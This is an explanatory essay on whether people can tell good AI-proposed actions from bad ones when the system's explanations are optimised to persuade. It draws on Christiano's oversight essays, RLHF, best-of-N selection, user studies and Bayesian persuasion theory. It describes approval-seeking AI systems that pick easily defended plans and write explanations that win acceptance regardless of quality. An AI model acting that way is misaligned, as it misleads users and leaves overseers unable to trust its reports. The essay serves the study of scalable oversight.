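# Whether persuasive AI explanations let people tell good actions from bad ones

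## The question and where it comes from

AI systems now advise people on matters they cannot check for themselves. The system proposes an action and explains it, and the person accepts or rejects the action based on the explanation.

Suppose a saver has £40,000 towards a house that she hopes to buy in three years. An AI system advises her to move the money from her savings account into a fund that lends to private companies, and explains why in two clear pages. She doesn't know how such funds work, has one evening to decide, and won't find out whether the plan was good until years later, so she has to judge it by the explanation. Her judgment may be reliable if the system's developer trained it to inform her, but that is much less clear if the developer trained it to get savers to say yes.

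Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI, described the general form of this problem in a short essay, *Human arguments and AI control*. The essay is undated, but it most likely dates from 2015 or the first weeks of 2016, because it was posted on *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, whose index page he last edited on 2 February 2016.

The term "AI control" in the title can mislead a reader today, because it now usually means guarding against models that might be working against their operators. In *Scalable AI control*, another post on the blog, Christiano defines it as the problem of getting AI systems to do what we want, to the best of their abilities. Most researchers now call that problem alignment. When Filan (2021) interviewed Christiano for a podcast, the introduction described the same line of work as aligning machine learning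 systems with human interests.

### Two definitions of a good action

Christiano starts from two ways of defining how good an action is, which can be called the explanation definition and the reflection definition. The first defines it as how good I would judge the action to be after hearing a detailed account of its advantages, disadvantages and alternatives. The second defines it as how good I would judge the action to be after a long, idealised process of thinking it over.

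The reflection definition is more attractive in theory, and Christiano worked out one version of it in *Implementing our considered judgment*. A person gets a question and a few days to answer it, using any tools they like and an oracle, J, which instantly answers any further question. Write R[J] for the answers the person reaches with J's help. J captures the person's considered judgment if J = R[J], meaning that J already gives the answers the person would reach by consulting it, so further reflection changes nothing. For instance, to find out whether white can win from some chess position, the person could ask J whether white can still win after each possible white move, and answer yes if J says yes for any of them. J's answers would come from the same procedure, applied one move later.

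Nobody can carry this out. Christiano's sketch of an implementation assumes an algorithm that predicts human answers extremely well, so the person steps in on only about one question in a hundred. He also concedes that a four-year-old's considered judgment about political economy would be no better than the child's first reaction, so the definition depends on the person already being wise enough to reflect well.

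The explanation definition requires far less. Developers can build a system that proposes an action and writes an explanation, have a person read it and give a score, and train the system towards higher scores. This also saves human attention, the scarcest resource. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*, reports Christiano's point that a good evaluation may take several hours for a decision the machine made in one second. Kumar gives the example of an amateur chess player studying a stronger player's move. A few minutes wouldn't be enough, but in a few hours she could consider every alternative and understand the move. A good explanation would teach her most of what she would have learned in those hours.

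Christiano's essay is about a problem with this approach. A system that learns from the score (the explainer) learns to write whatever raises that score. The person who decides (the judge) sees only text, so training can reward honesty only where the judge can detect it. Christiano therefore assumes the hard case, in which the explanations are "maximally compelling" and not motivated by honesty or a wish to help. The explanation definition works only if people can still reliably tell good actions from bad ones when they have only such explanations.

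Let e\*(a) be the explanation most likely to make the judge accept action a. The definition requires the judge, after reading e\*(a), to accept a when it is good and reject it when it is bad. If the best explanation for a bad action persuades the judge as often as the best explanation for a good one, the definition counts both as good. The problem is harder because the explainer usually chooses the action too. A system that seeks approval can search many actions for the one whose best explanation is most persuasive. A judge who classifies nine in ten actions correctly could therefore be shown the kind they misjudge far more often than one time in ten.

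For this to work, Christiano says, explanations must meet two requirements. First, they must explain any unfamiliar concepts and complicated reasoning they depend on. The saver has to learn what a lock-in period is, and why a fund whose loans seldom change hands can look steadier than it is, before she can make much sense of any statement about the fund's risk. Second, they must cover the alternatives to the action and the evidence against it. She learns little from two pages on the lending fund unless they also cover the savings account she already has and a government bond that matures in three years. Christiano remarks that the result may look more like an argument than an explanation, and he relaxes the problem a little by letting different parts of the explanation serve different goals. One system might write the case for the fund while another is rewarded for finding faults in it.

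The requirement about contrary evidence applies to judges as much as to explainers. A persuader includes unfavorable facts if leaving them out would make the judge harder to persuade, so a judge who knows to ask "compared with what?" gets a fuller explanation from the same self-interested source than a judge who doesn't. But knowing what to ask takes some knowledge of the subject, which the judge lacks. Christiano had described this problem in 2014 in *Of arguments and wagers*, where a judge called Judy must settle disputes even though she often cannot follow the most important considerations.

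### Persuasive, honest and useful explanations

"Maximally compelling" is one of several possible targets for an explanation. A persuasive explanation is one that somebody has selected, or trained a system to produce, because it makes the judge agree, whether or not the action is good. An honest explanation is meant to report truthfully what the explainer knows, believes or did. A useful explanation is meant to make the judge's decisions more accurate. The saver's case shows how much these can differ. Suppose the fund has returned 7% a year and does not release anyone's money for five years.

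A persuasive explanation might start with how inflation reduces the value of her savings, then mention the 7%, then present the five-year lock-in as protection against selling in a panic, and every sentence in it could be true.

An honest explanation might report that the system ranked 200 funds by expected return, assumed she would hold the investment for ten years, and estimated defaults from a short record, and that the fund has a five-year lock-in. This covers everything that drove the recommendation, but the lock-in takes up one line in forty, and she may not connect it with the house.

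A useful explanation could be much shorter: "You want this money in three years, and the fund will not return it for five." This leaves out nearly everything about how the system arrived at its proposal, but it is most likely to lead her to the right decision, to refuse.

For a different saver, who won't touch the money until retirement, the plan might be a good one, and then all three aims could produce much the same text. The texts differ mainly when the action is bad. Honesty and usefulness can also conflict. If a judge habitually gives risk too little weight, an explanation that overstates the risk might improve her decisions while misinforming her. What counts as a good explanation also depends on who is ranking, so *Towards the Role of Theory of Mind in Explanation* (2020) gives each agent its own preference ordering over explanations, since the explainer's favourite may not suit the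 recipient.

Researchers in the neighbouring field of interpretable machine learning had already met a similar problem. They often explain a complicated model by fitting a simpler one to it, such as a short decision tree, and showing people that instead. Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, divides the ways of doing this into descriptive and persuasive strategies. A descriptive strategy produces the explanation that matches the underlying model as closely as its format allows, and a researcher can check the match with an ordinary error measure, without asking any users. A persuasive strategy matches the model less closely in order to suit the user's knowledge, preferences or patience. Even cutting a decision tree from forty levels to ten so that a person can understand it counts as persuasive in this sense.

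Herman's worry is about what happens when user studies decide which explanations are good. People trust and understand models that agree with what they already expect. Past a certain point, then, the studies reward an explanation for resembling the user's mistaken beliefs, even if it describes the model less faithfully. The methods that score best get published, other researchers imitate them, and the field drifts towards persuasion without anybody having chosen it. One of Herman's proposed remedies is to write the pull of the user's expectations into the objective as an explicit term:

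$$C_{user} \sum_i \left(y_{user}(x_i) - \hat{y}_{expl}(x_i)\right)^2$$

Here $y_{user}(x_i)$ is what the user expects for case $i$, $\hat{y}_{expl}(x_i)$ is what the explanation predicts, and $C_{user}$, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the user trusts their own judgment over the explanation. The larger $C_{user}$ is, the larger the penalty for an explanation that contradicts the user. Because the term is explicit, a designer can at least see how much accuracy is traded for agreement.

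Herman's two categories don't exactly match the three aims. Pruning a tree to a readable size may well be useful, though Herman classifies it as persuasion. A descriptive explanation is faithful to the model, but that doesn't guarantee that the model's advice is good. A perfect account of how a bad financial model picked the lending fund is honest, yet the saver may still not notice what is wrong with the model.

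### How an explanation becomes persuasive

The simplest way to get a persuasive explanation is to tell a language model to argue for a plan as convincingly as it can. This takes almost no effort and needs no data about judges. How well it works depends on how well the model can already predict what will convince a reader.

Best-of-N selection adds a search for the most persuasive explanation. The model writes N different explanations of the same plan, a scoring model estimates how likely each is to convince the judge, and the judge sees only the one with the highest score. If each draft independently has a 5% chance of being able to convince a particular saver, and the scorer can recognise such a draft, the chance that the saver receives one is 1 − 0.95^N, which is 5% for one draft, 56% for sixteen and 96% for sixty-four. The model hasn't changed, and no individual draft need be an attempt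 to mislead. The pressure comes entirely from the selection, which ignores whether the plan is good. Christiano noticed a version of this problem even in his idealised reflection. *Implementing our considered judgment* warns that a person who searches through every possible answer by brute force may find one that is very persuasive but not accurate.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the model. People compare or rate its outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict those ratings. Training then adjusts the first model to make outputs with high predicted ratings more likely. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites three papers for the method's origins, by Akrour and colleagues (2014), Christiano and colleagues (2017; the same Christiano mentioned earlier), and Ouyang and colleagues (2022).

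RLHF can train a model to be persuasive without anyone asking for persuasion. It teaches the model to do good work if the raters can check that work, but otherwise it rewards work that looks good. Christiano's *Scalable AI control* gives the example of a system that plans parties better than its user does and gets its reward from the user. Training pushes it towards the plan that looks good to the user rather than the one that would make a better party. In the saver's case, the raters would see the plan and the two pages, but not her trying to get at her deposit three years later. RLHF also shapes the proposals themselves, so a system might learn to prefer plans that are easy to defend, regardless of what it says about them.

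### Judging an explanation and giving one

For explanations to work as Christiano intends, people must be able to evaluate them and the AI must be able to explain itself. Either ability could exist without the other. A system might give a complete and truthful account of its reasoning that no saver could assess. Or savers might be excellent judges of arguments, while the system's stated reasons had little to do with what produced its advice.

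Christiano thought the explaining half was hard for two reasons. A system may be much more sophisticated than its users, like a brilliant expert talking to a layperson. It may also be unable to communicate or to model what its listener knows, like a four-year-old who has trouble explaining their reasoning to anyone. Systems at the time were held back by the second difficulty, so he proposed studying the problem with human experts as the explainers. Language models have since removed most of that obstacle, at least for producing fluent, well-pitched explanations. Whether those explanations match the computation behind the advice is a separate and large research question.

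His essay deals only with the evaluating half, which is whether a person with little time and little background can reach the right verdict on what the AI presents. It does not consider whether the AI has given its real reasons. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, in *Human-AI Complementarity*, call human oversight critical to keeping AI safe and aligned with human values, and observe that AI capabilities are advancing rapidly. As they advance, the evaluating half becomes more pressing, because the overseer will more often be in the saver's position, reading an account of work that she could not have done herself.

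## How to measure whether people can tell good from bad

An experimenter would learn little about the saver's judgment from her one decision. If she turns the fund down, she may have noticed the lock-in, or she may turn down everything an AI system suggests. To find out which, the experimenter has to show judges many proposals, some good and some bad, and count how often they accept each kind.

### What a test needs

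The experimenter has to know which proposals are good (the ground truth) and hide this from the judges. Ground truth is hard to get for real advice, since it can take years to learn whether advice like the saver's was good. Most researchers therefore replace actions with questions that already have answers, such as whether a skin lesion is cancerous or a hotel review is fake. In these studies, following a correct answer stands in for accepting a good action.

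*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) used the asking prices of second-hand cars. Three automotive experts decided whether each price was reasonable or too high, without seeing the AI system's advice. Then 240 people judged the prices with that advice. Judging prices is an imperfect stand-in for judging actions, because anyone who rejects "overpriced" has chosen "reasonable", whereas a saver who rejects the fund still has to decide what to do with £40,000.

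The experimenter also fixes the share of bad proposals. Mishra and colleagues picked listings so that the advice was right on exactly 75% of them. A good system may make too few mistakes to study, so researchers often add more. In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022), people saw 89 images, 59 of which the AI had misclassified. The extra mistakes give better estimates of how people treat mistakes, but judges who notice how often the advice is bad may grow more suspicious than they would be of a product they use at home.

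The judges must also be unable to work out the answer themselves. Mishra and colleagues excluded professional car dealers and appraisers, who could price the car and ignore the explanation.

A study should include one group of judges who work without AI, another who see only the AI's recommendation, and a separate group for each kind of explanation, who see it with the recommendation. Without the recommendation-only group, researchers can't separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the recommendation itself.

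Bridgers and colleagues ran an unusually full set of these groups at Google DeepMind. Their raters checked whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate, and an AI fact-checker helped them in nine different ways. The most informative results come from 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence. Where it was right, unaided raters scored 71.3%, and raters who saw its search results and quoted evidence scored 79.3%. Where it was wrong, unaided raters scored 61.5% and raters who saw the evidence scored 64.0%, so the evidence did not make them less accurate. Raters who also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict scored 86% where it was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters where it was wrong. These two effects roughly cancelled out. If the researchers had tested only the full explanation, they would have found no significant overall benefit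 and would not have learned that the evidence alone helped.

### Acceptance rates, sensitivity and bias

Each decision has one of four outcomes.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Good action** | Correct acceptance | Missed good action |
| **Bad action** | False acceptance | Correct rejection |

The false acceptance rate is the share of bad actions that the judge accepts. Discernment is the share of good actions that the judge accepts minus the false acceptance rate.

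Discernment shrinks when a judge accepts nearly everything or nearly nothing, even if good and bad actions look as different to the judge as before. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, deals with this problem by separating how well someone can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people overseeing AI.

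The theory assumes that each proposal leaves the judge with an impression of how good it is. Good proposals make a better impression on average, but the two kinds overlap, and the judge accepts whatever falls above some threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions of good and bad proposals, in standard deviations:

$$d' = z(\text{acceptance of good}) - z(\text{acceptance of bad})$$

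The function z turns a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A judge with a d′ of 0 accepts good and bad proposals equally often. Response bias, c, describes where the threshold lies:

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(\text{acceptance of good}) + z(\text{acceptance of bad})\right]$$

A negative c means the judge leans towards accepting, and a positive c towards rejecting. Since z is infinite when a rate is 0% or 100%, researchers usually adjust the rates slightly. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), for instance, adds half a case to the number of yes answers and one case to the total.

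Suppose a judge reviews 1,000 actions, 850 of which are good. Without explanations, the judge accepts 70% of the good actions and 40% of the bad ones. Persuasive explanations raise these rates to 90% and 70%.

| | No explanations | Persuasive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Good actions accepted | 595 of 850 (70%) | 765 of 850 (90%) |
| Bad actions accepted | 60 of 150 (40%) | 105 of 150 (70%) |
| Discernment | 30 points | 20 points |
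| Sensitivity, d′ | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Response bias, c | −0.14 | −0.90 |
| Correct decisions | 685 (68.5%) | 810 (81%) |

Accuracy rises by 12.5 percentage points, which a developer could truthfully advertise, but the judge is no better at telling good actions from bad. Discernment has fallen by a third, and d′ has hardly changed, because the explanations made good and bad actions look better by about the same amount. Accuracy rose only because most of the actions were good, and a judge who accepted all of them unread would score 85%.

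The same explanations would look harmful with a different mix of actions. They raise accuracy only if more than 60% of the actions are good, and if half are good, accuracy falls from 65% to 60%. Accuracy also counts every mistake equally. The explanations lead the judge to accept 170 more good actions and 45 more bad ones, so they do net harm if the harm from a bad action is more than about 3.8 times the benefit of a good one. That ratio seems plausible for someone putting a house deposit into a fund.

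Mishra and colleagues found a similar pattern in real people. Participants who saw only the system's overall verdict judged 61.8% of the prices correctly. A second group also saw separate verdicts on the photographs and the specifications, plus written explanations, and got 66.9%. Following the system every time would have scored 75%. The second group followed the system's advice more often than the first, both when it was correct (77.4% against 67.8%) and when it was wrong (64.6% against 56.2%). Those rates give a poor d′ for both groups, 0.31 with the verdict alone and 0.38 with the fuller display, and they found no sign that the extra material helped people tell right advice from wrong. Nobody had selected these explanations for persuasiveness either.

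### Trust, agreement and confidence

Many researchers have asked people how much they trust the AI, which is easy to do. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI at the right moments, and 20 of them collected some kind of subjective rating. But people can trust a system highly because it agrees with them. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), a rating that included trust in the AI rose slightly with accuracy (a correlation of 0.26) and almost as much with overreliance on the AI (0.22). A high rating is therefore a poor way to tell whether someone is judging well or relying on the AI too much.

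Trust ratings may be lower when people read carefully. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that people who used the AI's explanations in their decisions said they relied on the AI more, while people who used the underlying evidence said they relied on it less. A developer who used such ratings to choose between designs could discourage people from looking at the evidence.

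The rate at which people agree with the AI at least measures behaviour, but it doesn't show which recommendations they agree with. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example in which the AI is right in two cases out of three and people follow it in two cases out of three. People who overrule it exactly when it is wrong are correct 100% of the time, while people who overrule it only when it is right are correct 33.3% of the time, even though both groups have the same rate of agreement.

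A yes-or-no answer also doesn't show how sure the judge is, so some experimenters ask for a probability instead. A judge is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the actions they rate as 80% likely to be good are good. To reward honest reports, experimenters can use a proper scoring rule, under which people expect to score best by stating what they believe. The penalty under one such rule is the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, which is 1 if the action is good and 0 if it is bad. If an explanation raises the judge's confidence that a bad action is good from 60% to 90%, the judge accepts the action either way, but the penalty grows from 0.36 to 0.81.

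Probabilities can also reveal improvements that yes-or-no answers miss. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, reanalysed an experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. With AI advice, people's probability estimates were better than those they had made alone, but their yes-or-no predictions were about as good as before. Calibration doesn't guarantee discernment, though. In the worked example, a judge who gave every action an 85% chance of being good would be perfectly calibrated but have no discernment.

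### What the judge thought beforehand

A judge may accept a recommendation for reasons unrelated to its explanation. Yang and colleagues found that people who know nothing else about an AI expect it to decide much as they would, so many judges probably start out expecting to agree. Researchers usually address this by asking the judge for a decision before showing the advice, then letting the judge revise that decision. Raees and Papangelis found this two-step procedure in 20 of the 22 experiments they examined.

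Only cases of initial disagreement then show whether the advice had any pull. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts them like this:

| First view | AI advice | Judge keeps first view | Judge switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct AI reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on subjects from skin cancer to deepfakes. When people disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. These pooled rates imply a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.43 and a strong bias towards rejecting advice. So the people in these datasets were stubborn rather than gullible, but they were still bad at knowing when to switch. Four of the datasets also had groups that saw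 explanations, 16 conditions in all, and the paper found no clear overall improvement in sensitivity.

Guo and colleagues use the first view to split lost performance into two parts. They compare real judges with an ideal judge who follows the AI equally often, but in the cases where following it helps most. The difference in performance between them is discrimination loss. Any further gain the ideal judge could make by following the AI more or less often is reliance loss. In an experiment with law school admission questions, people followed the AI too often, but this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. If that holds more widely, telling people to trust AI less would not help much.

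The two-step procedure can change the behaviour it is meant to measure. Bridgers and colleagues cite research in which committing to an answer first made people less prone to over-rely on AI. The procedure also works less well for judges who have no initial view, such as the saver. If an experimenter made her state a view of private lending funds, it would be a guess.

### The best an explanation could do

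If an explanation raises accuracy by two points, that might be nearly all of the possible gain or only a small fraction of it. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose calculating the largest possible gain before testing anyone.

They start with a score u(a, s) for taking action a when the true state of the world is s. The baseline is the best average score available to someone who never looks at the individual case:

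$$R_\varnothing = \max_a \, \mathbb{E}[u(a,s)]$$

In the worked example this is 85%, from accepting everything. The benchmark is the average score of an ideal reasoner who sees all the features x of each case and knows exactly how they relate to the truth:

$$R_X = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_a \, \mathbb{E}[u(a,s) \mid x]\right]$$

The difference, R_X − R_∅, is the most that looking closely at cases can add, and Guo and colleagues call it the theoretic value of explanation. They compare it with the behavioural value, which is how much better real people score with the explanation than without it. They also estimate how much of the possible gain people already achieve without the explanation, since it can't help much with what they already know.

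An explanation is worthless to the ideal reasoner because the AI computes it from the case and its own prediction, and the reasoner can already extract everything in it from those. Explanations can help people only because people miss some of that information.

Guo and colleagues applied this to two older studies. In one, people had to spot fake hotel reviews and did barely better than chance on their own, leaving much room for improvement. Heatmaps that highlighted the words behind the AI's verdict raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, and similar example reviews raised it by 8. But heatmaps that highlighted random words also raised it by 7 points, even though random highlighting cannot help anyone recognise a fake. More likely, people followed the AI more often when its verdict came with something that looked like an explanation, and the AI was right 87% of the time. Lai and Tan, who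 ran the original study, found that people accepted the AI's verdicts more often with random highlights than with none.

In the other study, people judged whether book and beer reviews were positive or negative. The behavioural value was between −2 points and +1 point for every kind of explanation, including those by human experts. People were already good at this task, and most of the explanations contained almost no useful information that people's own decisions lacked. Guo and colleagues point out that their method would have predicted that the explanations would not help.

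The benchmark is approximate because every review is a unique text, so the researchers had to group similar ones to estimate it. A more important limit in a case like the saver's is that the proof assumes the judge can see everything the explanation draws on. The saver can't inspect the fund's loans, so an explanation could give her new facts, and she couldn't tell whether they were true or what it left out.

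### Design choices that change the answer

Mishra and colleagues made participants look at each listing for at least 20 seconds, and the median participant finished all 16 listings and the questionnaires in 17 minutes, but Christiano had imagined people spending hours on one decision. A judge with only a minute can do little more than ask whether the text sounds right, so quick experiments probably understate what judges with more time could do.

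Incentives affect both how much effort people make and their threshold for accepting an action. Mishra and colleagues paid everyone £2.50, whatever their score. Raees and Papangelis describe evidence that people over-rely less when the reward for a correct answer justifies the effort. But when most advice is good, a flat bonus for each correct answer gives people a reason to accept almost everything. With a d′ of 0.78 and 85% good actions, the best strategy is to accept more than 99% of the good actions and about 97% of the bad ones, for a score of 85.1%. Penalising false acceptances more heavily would bring the task closer to the saver's.

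Feedback lets judges learn how often the AI is right and which explanations tend to come with its mistakes. The saver gets no feedback before she has to decide, so an experiment that reveals the answer after each case tests an easier problem. Even practice alone affects the results. As Bridgers and colleagues' pool of raters gained experience, their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence from the fact-checker then stopped helping with the low-confidence sentences, and the full display, with verdict and confidence, made raters less accurate than they were alone.

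Experimenters also have to create the gap in knowledge between explainer and judge. They can hide a document from the judge, although one well-chosen quotation may then close the gap, or they can pick a subject that takes years to learn, where no quotation will. Sometimes the explainer is less accurate than the judges. On the 280 low-confidence sentences, Bridgers and colleagues' fact-checker was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority verdict of unaided raters was right 71.3% of the time. Those results show how people use help from a weaker adviser, which is quite different from the situation Christiano had in mind.

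The last choice is whether the explainer picks its own side. Most AI advisers in these experiments argue for the answer they take to be correct, so they defend a wrong answer only by mistake, and the judge can reasonably assume they are usually right. In other experiments, the researcher assigns the side. In a consultancy, for example, one explainer argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time. The recommendation then carries no information, so the judge can rely only on the quality of the argument. Researchers can use this setup to measure the truth advantage, which is how much more often an explainer convinces the judge when its claim is true. Neither arrangement quite matches a system trained for approval, because that system would pick whichever side it could persuade the judge to accept.

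## What theory says a judge can learn from someone trying to persuade

Economists have studied since at least the early 1980s how much a buyer can learn from a seller who only wants a sale. Their models are mostly about salesmen, prosecutors and exam candidates, but they describe the saver's position fairly well. They rely on Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{P(\text{good}\mid e)}{P(\text{bad}\mid e)} = \frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})} \times \frac{P(e\mid \text{good})}{P(e\mid \text{bad})}$$

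After the judge reads explanation e, the odds that the action is good equal the odds before reading multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of e appearing for a good action divided by the probability of it appearing for a bad one. If the ratio is 1, the judge should ignore the explanation. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) calls such a signal neutral.

Suppose the saver thinks the plan is as likely to be good as bad. An explanation that the system would produce for 60% of good plans and 20% of bad ones should make her 75% sure that the plan is good. A more eloquent explanation that it would produce for 90% of good and bad plans alike should leave her at 50%. She needs to know whether the system could have written the same thing about a bad plan, and she can't learn that from the text alone.

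### Picking the best of many drafts

Best-of-N selection shows how the likelihood ratio can shrink. Suppose a single draft convinces the judge with probability 0.5 if the action is good and 0.2 if it is bad. The system writes N independent drafts and shows the judge a convincing one if there is one. She then accepts a good action with probability 1 − 0.5^N and a bad one with probability 1 − 0.8^N. The last column assumes that half of all actions are good.

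| Drafts | Good actions accepted | Bad actions accepted | Gap | Accepted actions that are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20% | 30 points | 71% |
| 2 | 75% | 36% | 39 points | 68% |
| 4 | 94% | 59% | 35 points | 61% |
| 8 | 99.6% | 83% | 16 points | 54% |
| 16 | over 99.9% | 97% | 3 points | 51% |

A little selection widens the gap, because good actions gain acceptances faster at first. But the last column falls from the start, so each acceptance gives the judge weaker evidence. Her rejections become stronger evidence but much rarer. With sixteen drafts, a rejected action is almost certainly bad, but she rejects fewer than 1.5% of all actions.

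These figures depend on the drafts being independent, but real drafts about one plan share the plan's facts. Suppose one bad plan in five sounds convincing in every draft, while the other four have a flaw that no wording can hide. The judge then accepts 20% of bad plans however many drafts the system writes. If the drafts for good plans still vary, she accepts nearly all good plans when the system writes many drafts, and the gap approaches 80 points. Selection therefore helps the judge if most bad plans have faults that she will notice however the system words the explanation, and the answer to Christiano's question depends largely on whether they do.

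The table also assumes that the judge is no harder to convince when she reads the best of sixteen drafts. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) works out what happens if she allows for this selection. The result depends on the noise, meaning whatever makes one draft more persuasive than another for reasons unrelated to the action's quality. Choosing the best of more drafts always helps her if the noise follows a bell curve, but always hurts her if it follows an exponential distribution, in which extreme values are more common.

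The example above fits both bell-curve and exponential noise. If the judge raises her threshold until she again accepts only 20% of bad actions, she accepts 77% of good actions with bell-curve noise and 43% with exponential noise, compared with 50% when she saw a single random draft. Bell-curve noise helps her because the best of sixteen drafts is lucky by about the same amount every time, so most of the remaining variation reflects the action itself. With exponential noise, extreme luck is more common, and one exceptionally persuasive draft can get a bad action accepted. Di Tillio and colleagues show that with bell-curve noise and an unlimited number of drafts, the judge would learn the truth completely.

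So a judge can learn a lot from the best of many drafts, but only if she knows roughly how many there were and how persuasive the best draft for a bad action would be. Sorensen (2017) presented an early version of this theory, which assumed a rational evaluator who knows about the selection. But the saver sees one explanation and doesn't know whether the system discarded fifteen others. If she keeps her old threshold, the bottom row of the table applies to her.

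The system may also write more drafts for bad actions than for good ones. If it keeps writing until a draft is convincing, it needs two drafts on average for a good action and five for a bad one. *Strategic Costly Sample Selection* (Lauermann and Wolinsky, 2025), an unfinished paper, models a sender who pays for each draw and shows only the best result. A sender who knows the truth may draw more when it is unfavourable, to imitate what a good case would have produced. Depending on the circumstances, the receiver can learn more or less from the selected result than from an unselected one. In an extreme case, if the system in the example wrote sixteen drafts for each bad action and one for each good action, the judge would accept 97% of the bad actions and 50% of the good ones.

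### A persuader who tells the truth

A persuader can leave a rational judge no better off even if all his evidence is true. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants to reach the right verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, for instance which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, and must by law report the full outcome.

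Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. An investigation that always revealed the truth would make her right every time and get the prosecutor convictions in 30% of cases. The best investigation for the prosecutor is less revealing. Out of 100 defendants, it points to guilt for all 30 who are guilty and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. Each of these 60 defendants is guilty with a probability of exactly one half, so the judge convicts them all. She is right about the 30 guilty defendants and the 40 she acquits, or 70% of the time, the same as if she had acquitted everyone without an investigation.

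The judge knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to win convictions, and she draws the correct inference from each result. Her discernment is quite high, at 57 points, because she convicts all of the guilty and 43% of the innocent. But the investigation has not improved her score, because the wrongful convictions cancel out what she gains from convicting the guilty. An experimenter who reported only discernment would miss this lack of improvement.

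A more cautious judge makes fewer false acceptances. If she considers a wrongful conviction three times as bad as a correct conviction is good, she must be 75% sure before she convicts. The prosecutor then gets 40 convictions from his best investigation, 10 of them wrongful. The judge still gains nothing by her own accounting, since the harm from those 10 equals the benefit from the other 30. Robertson found that the prosecutor benefits from persuasion even when the judge is extremely averse to such losses, provided he doesn't underestimate her aversion.

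The prosecutor gains from presenting evidence only because the judge would otherwise acquit. But if 85% of the system's proposals are good and the saver accepts by default, a system whose only goal is her approval gains nothing by giving her information that might change her mind.

A judge may learn a little more if she has several related decisions to make. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) models an AI system that sees a string of zeros and ones and wants the judge to guess "one" as often as possible, while the judge wants to guess correctly. When the system uses a strategy that is best for itself, her score is at most one and a half times what she would get by guessing from the prior alone. If she would get six guesses in ten right on her own, she could get at most nine right with the system, and the bound doesn't guarantee any improvement. If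 the digits are statistically independent, the system doesn't improve her score.

These conditions only partly hold for a reader of AI explanations. A developer fixes the AI's behaviour before the saver uses it, much as the prosecutor fixes his investigation in advance. But the judge also knows the investigation's design, including that three in seven innocent defendants will look guilty. The saver has no such figure for her adviser unless somebody has tested it on plans with known outcomes and told her the results. There is also no rule that makes the system report every analysis it ran. Tadepalli's *Bayesian persuasion* applies the persuasion model to AI, and the discussion there raises a more basic doubt. The model needs a list of the possible states of the world, and in most cases nobody could write one.

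### Facts that a buyer can verify

The judge can learn from the prosecutor's evidence because the prosecutor commits to an investigation before he knows the result. Frechette (2017) sorts the classic models by whether the sender makes such a commitment and whether the receiver can verify the claims. Economists call communication with neither commitment nor verification cheap talk. If an explainer always wants approval and the judge knows this, cheap talk can't inform the judge, because the explainer would use any words that won approval for a good action to win it for a bad one too.

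The judge is much better off if she can verify claims. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. He knows how many each box holds and may say nothing or be vague, but he can't lie. If he says there are at least six, the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, she should assume the box is empty. A seller who expects this suspicion does best by stating the exact number, even if he is a monopolist the buyer will never meet again.

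Milgrom reaches the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data and may conceal any of them but may not misreport them. The buyer assumes that whatever he withholds is unfavourable, so he discloses everything that matters to her decision. In the saver's case, if an explanation left out how long the fund keeps her money, she would assume the longest lock-in on the market. A fund with a five-year lock-in would therefore rather disclose it.

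This result depends on several conditions, and the saver's case doesn't meet most of them. She can verify the lock-in by reading the contract, but she can't check whether the fund's borrowers are sound. Grossman limits his result to facts that are easy to communicate and verify. His counterexample is a doctor who would have to teach a patient four years of medicine to explain his research on ulcers. The doctor could instead say that he is the best ulcer doctor in the world, but the patient couldn't check it. An AI system that knows more than its user must often make the same choice between an explanation the user can't follow and a claim the user can't check.

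The saver must also know what information the AI system has. Milgrom calls his own assumption extreme because it lets the buyer, in effect, verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." If the AI system might have no data on the fund's past defaults, the saver can't safely assume the worst when it doesn't mention them.

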